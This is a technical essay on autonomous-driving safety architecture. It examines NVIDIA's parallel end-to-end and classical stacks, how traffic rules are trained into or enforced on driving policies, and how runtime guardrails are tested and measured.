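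For Level 4, NVIDIA offers a larger hardware design called Hyperion 10, with two of its newer Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars and one lidar. If one computer's hardware fails, the other can keep driving. This does not by itself make the stacks independent, because both computers could have the same software flaw. NVIDIA could run the classical stack on a separate chip and have it rely on lidar to detect obstacles, but the company has not disclosed how it divides the work.

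### Alpamayo's changing role

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models, and its role in the car changed during 2026. On 5 January, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 would serve as a teacher model "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Developers were meant to distill it by training a smaller model to reproduce its outputs, then run the smaller model in the car.

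Huang's keynote on the same day gave a different impression. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes him saying that Alpamayo is trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", and TechInformed reports that he described it as one of the two stacks running in the vehicle. He may also have been using the name for a distilled version, in which case the two statements are compatible.

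The open models were not ready to drive a car on their own. Se cites NVIDIA's disclaimer that Alpamayo lacks critical sensor inputs and redundant safety mechanisms, and has not been through automotive-grade validation. The later Alpamayo 1.5 needs at least 24 GB of graphics memory to process one sample.

In April 2026, NVIDIA still presented Alpamayo on its DRIVE AV product page as a set of open models, datasets and simulation tools for development. By August the company stated that the model was "deployed on the E2E stack". In October it announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model made for this use. 凤凰网科技's report *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model with two billion parameters, designed to run ten times a second on a Thor chip. The family also gained a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model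 for safer robotaxis*.

By November, NVIDIA was using the name Alpamayo for more than the driving policy. It now sells the "Alpamayo Stack", which combines the reasoning model with "independent safety safeguards". A claim about Alpamayo's safety may therefore refer to an open research model, a small model in the car, or the whole system including its guardrail.

The studies of whether Alpamayo's stated reasons match its driving used the open models, and a distilled model may behave differently. NVIDIA has not disclosed which version the CLA runs. The car probably does not run Alpamayo 2 Edge as announced, because NVIDIA designed that model for Thor and the CLA has an Orin.

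### What the certificates cover

NVIDIA lists several certificates and assessments from two German testing organisations. Most concern ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. It grades requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest.

| What the assessors examined | Result | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | Conforms to ISO 26262 at ASIL D | TÜV SÜD |
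| Core development processes | Certified to ISO 26262 at ASIL D | TÜV SÜD |
| Chip, platform and software engineering processes | Certified to the cybersecurity standard ISO 21434 | TÜV SÜD |
| Orin chip | Meets ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones | TÜV SÜD |
| Orin board, and the chip and board together | Meet ASIL D requirements at the concept stage | TÜV SÜD |
| DRIVE AV | Completed a United Nations safety assessment for complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland |

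Only the last row concerns the driving software as a whole, and it lists an assessment rather than an ISO 26262 certificate. NVIDIA has disclosed little about the assessment's scope, so it is unclear how closely TÜV Rheinland examined the arbitration.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that checks how partners integrate its products. According to NVIDIA, the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. The accreditation covers the laboratory's competence and is not an approval of DRIVE AV.

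Some of NVIDIA's later claims are harder to trace. Self Driving Cars 360's *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, a repost of the company's June 2026 article, describes the successor to DriveOS as certified and compliant with ASIL D but names no assessor. In August NVIDIA called the classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified" without naming a standard or an assessor. Stellar Moments' summary of the January keynote describes every line of code and every chip as safety-certified, which the published list does not support.

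Even a full set of ISO 26262 certificates would not show that the neural policy drives safely. A certified operating system can run a neural network exactly on schedule while the network outputs a path into a lorry. That hazard comes from an inadequate policy rather than a malfunction, so it falls under a different standard, ISO 21448. NVIDIA says in its safety report that it follows both standards, but its list of certificates includes none for ISO 21448.

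### Why the Euro NCAP result does not test the arbitration

Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, gave the CLA five stars and named it the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. NVIDIA and Mercedes both present this as support for the car's safety design. The rating measures protection of adult occupants, children and vulnerable road users, as well as safety assistance systems, according to Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026).

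The first two mostly depend on how well the car protects people in a crash. The other two are more relevant to driving software because they cover automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance. The CLA scored 85% for safety assistance. NVIDIA's rule-based layer includes the emergency brake, so this score is good evidence that one part of the guardrail works in standard tests.

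But the emergency brake can pass such a test without the end-to-end stack proposing anything, so the arbitration never has to choose between two plans. To test the arbitration, engineers could give the car deliberately bad end-to-end plans, as Pek and Althoff did with the main planner of their BMW, and record which stack drove and what happened next. They would also need to give it good plans in unfamiliar places and count the needless interventions.

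### The case for two complete stacks

Huang gave the main reason for running the classical stack during a filmed drive, when he told Wu that "we don't know what it can't do", referring to Alpamayo. Hawkins reports Huang's argument that engineers can verify the classical stack more easily because they build it with established methods. They can trace a decision to a detected sign or a violated distance and correct the rule responsible. A carmaker can also adjust the rules for each country without retraining the policy.

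A complete stack is also a more useful fallback than braking alone, which can leave the car stuck. A classical planner can continue along the lane, change lanes or find a place to stop. It could keep driving even if the end-to-end software crashed, as long as the chip and sensors still worked.

There is also a commercial reason to run the classical stack. Carmakers need emergency braking and lane-keeping support for safety ratings whether or not they adopt an end-to-end policy, so some of the stack's perception and rules would exist anyway.

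Huang has called the combination unique. Hawkins disputes this because other developers also pair end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules. Zoox's separate collision checker is a related design, but it is not a second complete driving system.

### Objections

#### A weaker driver overruling a stronger one

NVIDIA uses the end-to-end stack because it is supposed to drive better than the classical stack. Letting the classical stack overrule it could therefore make the car safer or less safe, depending on when the classical stack takes over.

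Suppose the end-to-end plan is dangerous in 10 of 10,000 difficult situations. The classical stack catches nine of these but also wrongly blocks 1% of the safe plans, about 100 of them. It takes over 109 times in all. If a fraction $q$ of its own plans are dangerous, the car now faces

$$1+109\,q$$

dangerous plans instead of 10. The guardrail helps as long as $q$ is below about 8%. The end-to-end stack's own rate is 0.1%, so the classical stack could be some 80 times worse as a driver and still make the car safer.

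A confidence rule leaves much less room for error by the classical stack. If the rule hands over 500 unfamiliar situations, including five of the 10 dangerous plans, the total is $5+500q$, and the classical stack helps only if $q$ is below 1%. The classical stack is also likely to do worst in these situations, as Autoware found with its own. Falling back to it there makes sense if it slows down and stops, but much less if it tries to finish the manoeuvre.

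#### The cost of maintaining both

According to Stellar Moments' summary of the keynote, the classical stack took six to seven years to build. NVIDIA must keep its detectors, maps of traffic rules and planner up to date for every country while training and testing the end-to-end model. Each new version of either stack changes how often the two disagree, so engineers must retest the combination. In the CLA, the two stacks also share one chip's computing power, which limits the size of the policy. A simpler checker with a basic stopping manoeuvre would need less engineering and computing power, but the car would stop more often.

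#### Abrupt handovers

The two stacks may have incompatible plans. Suppose a van is parked in the lane, the end-to-end stack plans to steer around it, and the classical stack plans to stop behind it. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the classical stack takes over 20 m before the van, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s², which is noticeable but ordinary. If it takes over 10 m before the van, it has to brake at 5 m/s². At 5 m, the required braking is 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage, and the car may already be partly in the next lane.

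A Simplex switch avoids this by handing over only while the trusted controller can still recover. Huang's description includes no such test. If the evaluator switches only after confidence drops, the classical stack may take over in a situation it can no longer handle. NVIDIA could prevent this by having the classical stack continuously plan from the car's actual position, and by rejecting any end-to-end plan that would leave that stack without a safe response. The company has not disclosed whether it does this.

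Repeated switching is a related problem. If confidence keeps crossing the threshold, the car could start to pass the van, brake, and start again. Jäger and colleagues' rule of returning control only once the vehicle is well inside the safe region would help, but it would keep the classical stack driving for longer.

At Level 2, the driver can correct a bad handover if they notice it in time. That will not be possible in the Level 4 "robolimousines" that Mercedes and NVIDIA announced as a goal on 16 October 2026. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, reports that the cars would keep the parallel safety stack and that the companies have not named a model or date.

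## Choosing which traffic rules to train in and which to enforce on the road

In Ali Kani's example, NVIDIA's classical stack blocks an illegal right turn that the end-to-end policy proposes. NVIDIA could also train the policy not to propose the turn. For every traffic rule, developers can train the policy to follow it, enforce it on the road, or do both.

Driving systems often break traffic law unless developers build the rules in. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, monitored 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition in which real cars drove among virtual traffic. Of these, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to someone with priority, such as a pedestrian at a marked crossing. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures do not show how often these systems break the law in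 ordinary traffic.

### Putting rules into training

The simplest way to train in a rule is to filter the demonstrations. Developers run a rule checker over recorded drives and delete those that break the rule, such as drives where people rolled through a stop sign. The checker doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use the whole recording, including what happened after a possible violation. But filtering can't add examples of good driving that are missing from the recordings.

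To generate training examples, *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) made eight planners obey traffic signs in a simulator and kept only the runs that reached the destination without breaking the rule under test. It then trained PlanT 2.0 on up to two of the best runs per scene.

Developers can also add penalties to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\sum_i\lambda_i J_i(\tau)$$

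Here $J_i$ measures how badly trajectory $\tau$ breaks rule $i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight given to that violation. Waymo used penalties early on. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that imitating human driving was not enough on its own, even with 30 million examples. They altered the recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, and added losses that penalised both.

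A penalty works best if it grows smoothly with the violation, because training can then use its gradient to reduce the violation. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) uses a penalty close to $[\max(0,z/\sigma)]^2$, where $z$ is the size of the violation and $\sigma$ is 0.5 m for collisions. Before rescaling, the penalty is 4 for intruding 1 m into the safety margin and 0.01 for intruding 5 cm. It therefore puts little pressure on the policy to eliminate very small violations.

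#### Rewards

In another Waymo study, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined reinforcement learning with imitation by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{human}}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second term encourages the policy to choose the actions human drivers chose. The reward $R$ covered only safety and fell when the car came within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge.

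The combined method was trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. On the hardest 1% of test scenes, it collided or left the road in 2.6% of cases, 38% less often than the better of two imitation methods (4.2%). But on a test set of all scenes, it failed slightly more often than that imitation method (2.8% against 2.5%), and it covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers had, compared with 97% for the imitation method.

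The reward also left out traffic rules, so the policy had to learn them through imitation. Among 40 sampled failures of each method, seven of the combined method's were collisions after the car had strayed into another lane or merged badly, compared with none of the imitation method's. The sample is small, but it illustrates a general risk that a policy will break a rule its reward omits in order to do better on one the reward includes.

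#### Imitating a rule-based scorer

Hydra-MDP learns to predict the scores that a rule-based simulator would give each candidate trajectory. For candidate $i$ and rule $m$, let $\hat S_i^m$ be the simulator's score and $S_i^m$ the network's prediction. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{rules}}=-\sum_{m,i}\Big[\hat S_i^m\log S_i^m+(1-\hat S_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\Big]$$

Because the network has only sensor data, it has to learn which sensor patterns precede a violation.

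*Hydra-MDP* compares training rules into the planner with checking them after planning. On NAVSIM, a planner trained only to imitate people scored 79.7. Adding a rule check based on the perception network's own detections raised the score to 79.9, while training the planner to predict the rule scores raised it to 82.6. The check may have helped so little because its scene description was poor, so this result is only weak evidence against runtime checks that have better information. A larger version of the planner scored 83.0 when it learned a separate score for each rule and 80.2 when it learned only the overall score.

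With further changes the planner reached 86.5, but it still left the drivable area in 4% of test scenes.

#### Learning which place is riskier

A risk field assigns a danger value to each location around the car. Engineers have traditionally set these values with formulas, but nobody can measure whether a location's true risk is 0.6 or 0.7. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules only to decide which of two locations is riskier. Places that the car and another road user would occupy at the same time rank highest, followed by places where their paths cross at different times, and then places that only another road user will occupy.

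If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the predicted risks of two locations, and $y_{ij}$ is $+1$ when the first is riskier and $-1$ when the second is, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma-y_{ij}(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

The training loss is zero once the network ranks the pair correctly by a margin $\gamma$. The finished car does not contain the rules, which influence its driving only through the features that the risk predictor shares with the planner.

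This policy succeeded on 167 of 220 Bench2Drive routes, compared with 152 for a version of TransFuser++ that also used four frames of input. It had collisions on 35 routes, while TransFuser++ had them on 50. With a single frame, however, the new policy did slightly worse than TransFuser++. Training on risk rankings gave a success rate of 75.9%, compared with 70.5% for absolute risk values. Removing the risk predictor cut success to 45.5%, but this probably exaggerates the predictor's value. TransFuser++ has no risk predictor and succeeded on 69.1% of routes, so something else must have gone wrong in the policy when its predictor was removed.

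### Writing the law as a formula

A checker that enforces traffic law often has to judge the order of events. At a stop sign the car must halt before it crosses the line, so its state at any single moment cannot show whether it complied. Temporal logic handles this by adding operators such as "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$) to ordinary logic:

$$\neg\,\text{cross}\;\,\mathbf{U}\;\,\text{stopped}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(v\le v_{\text{limit}})$$

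The first formula forbids the car from crossing the line until it has stopped. The second requires it to stay within the speed limit at all times. Signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements, also calculates the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. For the speed limit, this is the smallest value of $v_{\text{limit}}-v(t)$ over the trajectory. If the limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and the plan peaks at 15 m/s, the margin is −1.1 m/s, which the guardrail can use to determine how much to correct.

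*REDriver* (2024) enforces Chinese traffic law by checking planned trajectories and commands against formulas that encode the law, then changing the signal most likely to restore compliance. It made violations significantly less likely in test scenarios designed to cause them. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) also calculates where the car can still go and uses this to repair the plan.

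Translating the law into formulas is harder. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) does this for dual carriageways, and *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) cites similar work on German intersection rules. But legal wording is often vague, and *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) points out that people interpret the same sentence differently. An engineer who turns "keep a sufficient distance" into a number is therefore deciding something the legislature left open.

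Language models can speed up the translation, but somebody still has to check it. Jian and colleagues' system matched 310 Chinese legal provisions to the road conditions they apply to. It found about 95% of the correct conditions, but roughly a quarter of the conditions it selected were wrong. A guardrail that used these matches without review would enforce some rules in the wrong places.

### Rulebooks: deciding which rule yields

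Sometimes no available plan satisfies every rule. If each rule can veto a plan, the car must then reject every plan and use its fallback. A rulebook instead ranks the rules so that the car can choose the least bad plan. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule $r_k$ gives a plan a number, which is zero if the plan complies and larger for worse violations. If the rules are in strict order from $r_1$ down, plan $x$ is better than plan $y$ when

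$$r_k(x)<r_k(y)\quad\text{for the first } k \text{ at which } r_k(x)\ne r_k(y)$$

When a rulebook ranks its rules, a lower-ranked rule affects the choice between plans only if they tie on every rule above it. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, which lets a regulator set the important priorities and a manufacturer decide the rest. In *ScenicRules* (2026), the order can depend on the situation. For example, for an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above keeping to its side of the road.

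nuTonomy's Level 4 software used about 15 rules within a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### A double-parked van

Suppose a delivery van is double-parked and leaves only 1.2 m of the lane free. The car is 1.9 m wide, so it has to cross a solid centre line to get past. It has three plans, and the oncoming lane is clear:

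| Plan | Collision | Blocked | Clearance below 1 m | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with 0.5 m clearance | No | No | 0.5 m | 1.2 m |
| Pass with 1 m clearance | No | No | 0 | 1.7 m |

#### Trained penalty

Suppose training deducts 1 point per second of delay, 30 for crossing a solid line and 1,000 for a collision. Passing is then worthwhile if the van would otherwise block the car for more than 30 seconds, which seems reasonable. But the same penalties favour overtaking a queue at a red light if the wait would be 40 seconds. They also favour passing the van with a 2% risk of collision over waiting a minute, because passing loses 30 + 20 = 50 points on average and waiting loses 60. Higher penalties make such choices rarer, but a long enough delay can still outweigh any finite penalty.

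Imitation would help here because human drivers pass vans but seldom overtake queues at red lights. The policy could learn to slow early, edge out for a better view and pull back in smoothly. But a developer who filters out every recording of someone crossing a solid line would also delete these examples.

Training a traffic rule into a driving policy leaves no rule in the car that an engineer could inspect. If the policy crosses a line on the road when it shouldn't, the developer has to find suitable training data and retrain it, and still cannot be sure that it won't make the same mistake somewhere else.

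#### Hard veto

A checker that forbids crossing solid lines rejects both passing plans, and the car waits until the van leaves. The log shows exactly which rule stopped it. Where local law allows drivers to cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, the developer can add an exception:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{cross solid line}\rightarrow(\text{obstacle parked}\wedge\text{oncoming lane clear})\big)$$

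Both conditions are harder to evaluate than the original rule. The checker has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic, and it has to see far enough ahead. If the manoeuvre covers 26 m at 5 m/s, it takes 5.2 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 14 m/s travels 73 m. The checker therefore needs a clear view of about 99 m, plus a margin, and would have to refuse the manoeuvre on a bend that blocks this view.

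Every exception also makes it possible for a missed hazard to cause harm. The plain veto keeps the vehicle in its lane, so failing to detect an oncoming car is harmless, but with the exception the same failure can let the vehicle cross into a head-on collision.

#### Ordered rulebook

A rulebook might rank the rules, from most to least important, as avoiding collisions, not staying blocked, keeping clearance, and not crossing a solid line. Under this ranking, both passing plans are better than waiting, which leaves the car blocked, and passing with 1 m of clearance is better than passing with 0.5 m. If an oncoming car appears, both passing plans would cause a collision, so the car waits until the road is clear.

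Engineers can predict how changing the order of the rules will change the car's behavior. If the solid line outranks clearance, the car passes with only 0.5 m of clearance. Censi and colleagues demonstrated a similar switch with two rulebooks for overtaking a stationary vehicle. If the solid line outranks blockage, the car waits indefinitely, as it would under the hard veto.

For this van, the rulebook gives the best result of the three, but it depends on careful definitions. "Blocked" must exclude a queue at a red light, or the car will overtake the queue. Under a strict order, even tiny differences are decisive, so the car might swing much further over the line to gain a centimetre of clearance. Developers can avoid this by ignoring differences below a set tolerance. The rulebook also works only if the policy or a recovery planner has proposed a way past the van.

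Computing a plan that follows a strict order of rules can also take too long. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) approximates the order with penalties whose weights differ by orders of magnitude. Its controller replans ten times a second, taking a median of 28 ms each time. But because the controller squares the violations, small ones are penalised very little. With weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for efficiency, a safety violation of 0.05 adds a penalty of 2.5, the same as an efficiency violation of about 1.6. The researchers acknowledge that the weights favour the intended order without guaranteeing it. Unlike a penalty used only in training, however, these penalties apply while the car is driving, and the controller records how far it relaxed each rule so that engineers can check.

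### Training and enforcement on the same planner

*TrafficSignBench* compares the two methods fairly directly. Smirnova and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0 unchanged, with rules constraining its actions, and after training on the filtered runs. A drive counted as a success if the car obeyed the sign under test and reached its destination.

| Type of rule | Unchanged | Rules enforced | Rules trained in |
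|---|---|---|---|
| Right of way | 5.8% | 82.6% | 57.2% |
| Speed | 29.8% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 0.7% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| Route restrictions | 1.1% | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| All 29 scenario types | 5.9% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

Enforcement worked best where the car mainly had to slow down or wait, while training worked better where it had to find another path. In the route tests, for instance, the shortest route to the destination was illegal, and blocking it does not ensure that the planner can complete the longer one. The trained version also collided on fewer drives (12.0% compared with 28.5%).

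The unchanged planner had no access to the rules, so its low scores are unsurprising. The trained version learned from all eight constrained planners, the best of which scored 80.0%, so it had better teachers than the enforced PlanT 2.0 alone. It also relied on the simulator to identify each sign. When the researchers removed that information, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on a smaller set of drives. A real car would have to read the signs itself, and a misread sign could make either method fail.

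Even with this help, the constrained planners obeyed the tested sign in 94.3% to 98.4% of drives, compared with 96.6% for the trained planner. An enforced rule therefore guarantees compliance only if the code covers every case and the car can physically make the correction.

#### DriveSafer

DriveSafer uses both methods on one policy, DiffusionDrive. In training, Sural and Rajkumar penalize the policy for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. On the road, the system creates variants of the policy's preferred trajectory by changing its heading and speed by 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It scores these along with the policy's second and third choices, using a map and the predicted motion of other road users, and follows the safest.

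Sural and Rajkumar call zero-score cases on NAVSIM catastrophic failures. DriveSafer cut these by 48%, from 653 to 340. Failures from leaving the drivable area fell by over 65%, from 448 to 154. By subtraction, failures with other causes fell by only 9%, from 205 to 186. DriveSafer's improvement therefore came mostly from keeping the car on the road, and it did much less to prevent collisions.

Sural and Rajkumar credit both the training and the runtime check but report no ablation (a test with one part removed) that would separate their effects. The runtime check may have contributed more, though the evidence for this is weak. The published drivable-area penalty is the same whether a point lies 10 cm or 10 m off the road, so training gets little indication of which way to move the trajectory unless the software smooths the boundary. The runtime check doesn't need that indication because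 it can compare several trajectories with the map, though it must know the car's position to within a fraction of a lane.

### Sorting four kinds of rule

A rule is suitable for enforcement on the road if the checker can observe everything the rule depends on, the rule has few exceptions, and a mistaken correction does little harm.

| Rule | Suitability for enforcement | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
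| Speed limits | High | The car's speed and the current limit |
| Red lights | High, with an exception for late changes | The light for the car's lane and the position of the stop line |
| Right of way | Partial | Who has priority and how everyone will move |
| Police signals | Low | Who is directing traffic, what the gesture means and whom it addresses |

Speed limits are the easiest rules to enforce on the road. A checker only has to compare the car's speed with the limit, and the usual correction is to ease off the accelerator. The main risk is a wrong limit from an old map or a misread sign. If a checker wrongly applies a 50 km/h limit on a motorway, hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the checker should cap how strongly it brakes for speed alone. Training is useful for choosing a suitable speed below the limit, for example in rain or near a school.

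Red lights also suit enforcement, because the rule is clear and breaking it can be deadly. The checker needs an exception for a light that changes too late for the car to stop. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s². If the light turns red when the car is 6 m from the line, a strict veto would stop it 4 m past the line, perhaps on a crossing. The rule should forbid crossing the line only if the car had room to stop after the light changed. Engineers can then train the policy to approach lights gently, so that the veto is rarely needed.

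Right of way needs both training and enforcement. In *TrafficSignBench*, enforcing it worked much better than training, but the simulator specified which rule applied, and the other vehicles followed a simple driving formula. On real roads, people wave each other through or give up their priority, so no fixed rule settles who goes first. A sensible division is to enforce a minimum, such as never forcing a driver with priority to brake hard, and to train the policy to judge gaps and signal its intentions by edging forward.

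Police signals are the least suited to enforcement, because an officer's gesture can override the lights, signs and markings that the other rules depend on. *TrafficSignBench* does not cover police signals. A trained network should recognise the gestures, and the guardrail should decide how much evidence each one needs. It can brake for a stop signal even if the network is only fairly confident, because an error would probably cause a needless stop. A signal to drive through a red light switches off a protection, so the guardrail should require stronger evidence, such as agreement from a second detector. At Level 2, the driver can decide whether to proceed, but a Level 4 car may have to wait for remote staff and could block the junction in the meantime.

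## Testing whether the guardrail helps

A guardrail can enforce every rule it contains and still leave the car no safer, for example because it acts too late or its braking causes other crashes. The basic test is to run the same policy with and without the guardrail and compare the results. Developers can do this in five stages, and the cheap early ones reveal many errors before anyone is at risk.

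### From recordings to the road

#### Replay

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the policy and the guardrail and log the checker's decisions. Every version receives the same input, so any difference in the decisions must come from a change in the software. Replay is also useful for counting how often a checker would reject ordinary driving, as Pek and Althoff did with their Munich recordings.

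Replaying a recorded drive is reliable only up to the guardrail's first intervention. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 m/s with another car 12 m behind, and the guardrail would have braked at 4 m/s². After two seconds, the braking car would be 8 m behind its recorded position, so the recorded images would show the road from the wrong place. Just under half a second later, the recorded car behind would drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide a conflict. A recorded pedestrian who waited because the car kept going will still wait when the guardrail slows the car, while a real one might step out.

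For these reasons, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that replay cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. Recovery is the main purpose of a fallback. Generating new camera images solves only part of the problem. *DriveE2E* (2025) simulates the view from the car's new position, but the other road users still follow their recorded paths.

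#### Simulation with reacting traffic

In a reactive simulation, an intervention changes what happens next, so engineers can see whether the car recovers, gets stuck or gets hit from behind. The result depends on how the simulated drivers behave, and *DriveE2E* warns that models of reacting traffic may be unstable or unrealistic. If the simulated car behind always brakes in time, harsh braking will look harmless, so engineers should vary how closely the cars behind follow and how quickly they react.

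Results also depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller, so Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test based on real recordings and one with reacting traffic. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on eight planners. The planners' ranking by overall NAVSIM score was close to their ranking in closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for NAVSIM's collision score alone was 0.45. A guardrail that improves only the collision score in replay may therefore do little to improve a whole drive.

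#### Deliberate faults

A good policy rarely proposes anything dangerous, so ordinary tests may trigger the guardrail only a few times. Engineers can get more cases by replacing the policy's output with bad plans. Tsai and Hariri define each fault by its type, starting condition, duration, severity and expected hazard, so they can repeat it with different guardrails. In their tests, a monitor that covered only driving safety triggered the fallback about 50 times per run but detected none of the mission faults, so frequent interventions don't show that a guardrail is detecting the right hazards.

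Fault tests measure how often the guardrail handles a given fault but not how often that fault occurs, and engineers can inject only the faults they think of. A weak policy makes mistakes that are more natural than injected faults. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) put the same safety filter around a strong and a weak robot policy. The filter cut the weak policy's violations by 63.6% and did not override the strong one unnecessarily. A car developer could run the same test with an early version of its own policy as the weak one. It should also inject faults into the guardrail itself, such as a blocked sensor or a late message.

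#### Silent running

The guardrail can then run in real cars without being connected to the controls. Engineers count its alarms and measure its delays on the actual hardware, in weather and places that no test set covers. People have to review each alarm to decide whether the proposal was dangerous. Missed hazards are harder to count because they trigger no alarm, though driver takeovers are a sensible place to look for them.

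The results of silent running depend on who is driving. If a human drives, the policy proposes actions from positions the human chose, so its errors cannot accumulate. If the policy drives under supervision, the guardrail has to judge situations the policy created. In both cases silent running, like replay, cannot show what would have happened after an intervention.

#### Limited use

Finally, the developer lets the guardrail intervene in a few cars, or only on certain roads. This is the first test of how real passengers and the drivers behind them respond. With a small fleet, the developer can find common faults quickly but learns little about rare ones.

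Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) describes a common fault, false alarms. On 23 October 2021, Tesla released new software to a limited group of early users, and by the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla cancelled pending installations and, on affected cars, switched off emergency braking or restored older software. It began sending out a fix the following day. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The limited release worked well, but some drivers temporarily lost the protection of emergency braking because of the false alarms.

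### Measuring the effect

Two of the necessary measures describe the checker: the share of dangerous proposals it misses and the number of needless interventions it makes per hour or kilometre. Three more describe what an intervention achieves.

**Time left to act** runs from the alarm to the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent the crash. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, it is

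$$t_{\text{left}}=\frac{d-v^2/2a}{v}-L$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its braking deceleration and $L$ the delay before the brakes act. At 15 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 s, an alarm at 40 m leaves 1.1 s. An alarm at 20 m comes 0.2 s too late, and the car hits an obstacle that the checker correctly detected. Tsai and Hariri found a similar problem with a monitor that checked only the current state. It detected 41% of the mission faults, but the success rate was the same 44% as with no guardrail.

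**Harm caused by the intervention** includes crashes, injuries and near misses that would not have happened without it, such as when the vehicle behind has to brake hard.

**Lost progress** covers added travel time and unfinished trips. The number of interventions is a poor measure of it, because a stuck car can trigger the guardrail repeatedly. With a refined scene but no recovery planner, *AutoAgent0* recorded 54 recovery triggers per kilometre. Adding the planner reduced this to 20.

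Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, combine such measures into three totals. They designed them for monitors of perception networks, but the same definitions work for a driving guardrail. Let $S$ be a safety score and $M$ a score for progress, with subscripts 0 for the policy alone, $g$ for the policy with its guardrail and $*$ for an ideal system. Averaged over the test situations,

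$$\text{safety gain}=\overline{S_g-S_0},\qquad \text{residual hazard}=\overline{S_*-S_g},\qquad \text{availability cost}=\overline{M_0-M_g}$$

Suppose a policy alone would crash ten times over some distance, and an ideal system would never crash. A guardrail prevents eight of those crashes but causes a new one. The safety gain is then seven crashes, and the residual hazard is three. Reporting that the guardrail "prevents 80% of crashes" would be true but would omit the crash it caused.

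### How often one in a million happens

At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, if one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, the average time between needless interventions is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000}\approx 28\ \text{hours of driving}$$

Someone who drives an hour a day would experience a needless intervention about once a month. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would have 360 a day. To reduce the rate to one per 10,000 hours, the checker could wrongly intervene only about three times per billion checks.

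Consecutive checks are not independent, however. A shadow that the checker mistakes for an object might last half a second and trigger five checks in a row. The same error rate per check would then produce one false intervention every 139 hours instead of every 28, so engineers should count each episode once. Requiring two alarms in a row would lengthen the 28 hours to 28 million if errors were independent, but it helps much less when they persist, because the same shadow would also trigger the second alarm.

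Real hazards may be much rarer than false alarms. If the policy proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours, and the guardrail catches nearly all of these but also intervenes needlessly once every 28 hours, it makes about 36 needless interventions for each useful one. The guardrail can still be worthwhile if the needless interventions are gentle.

### When needless braking injures people

Zoox's robotaxis show the risk of abrupt braking. Claims Journal (2025) reports that US regulators opened an investigation in May 2024, after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. NHTSA eventually found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users. Three of the collisions caused injuries.

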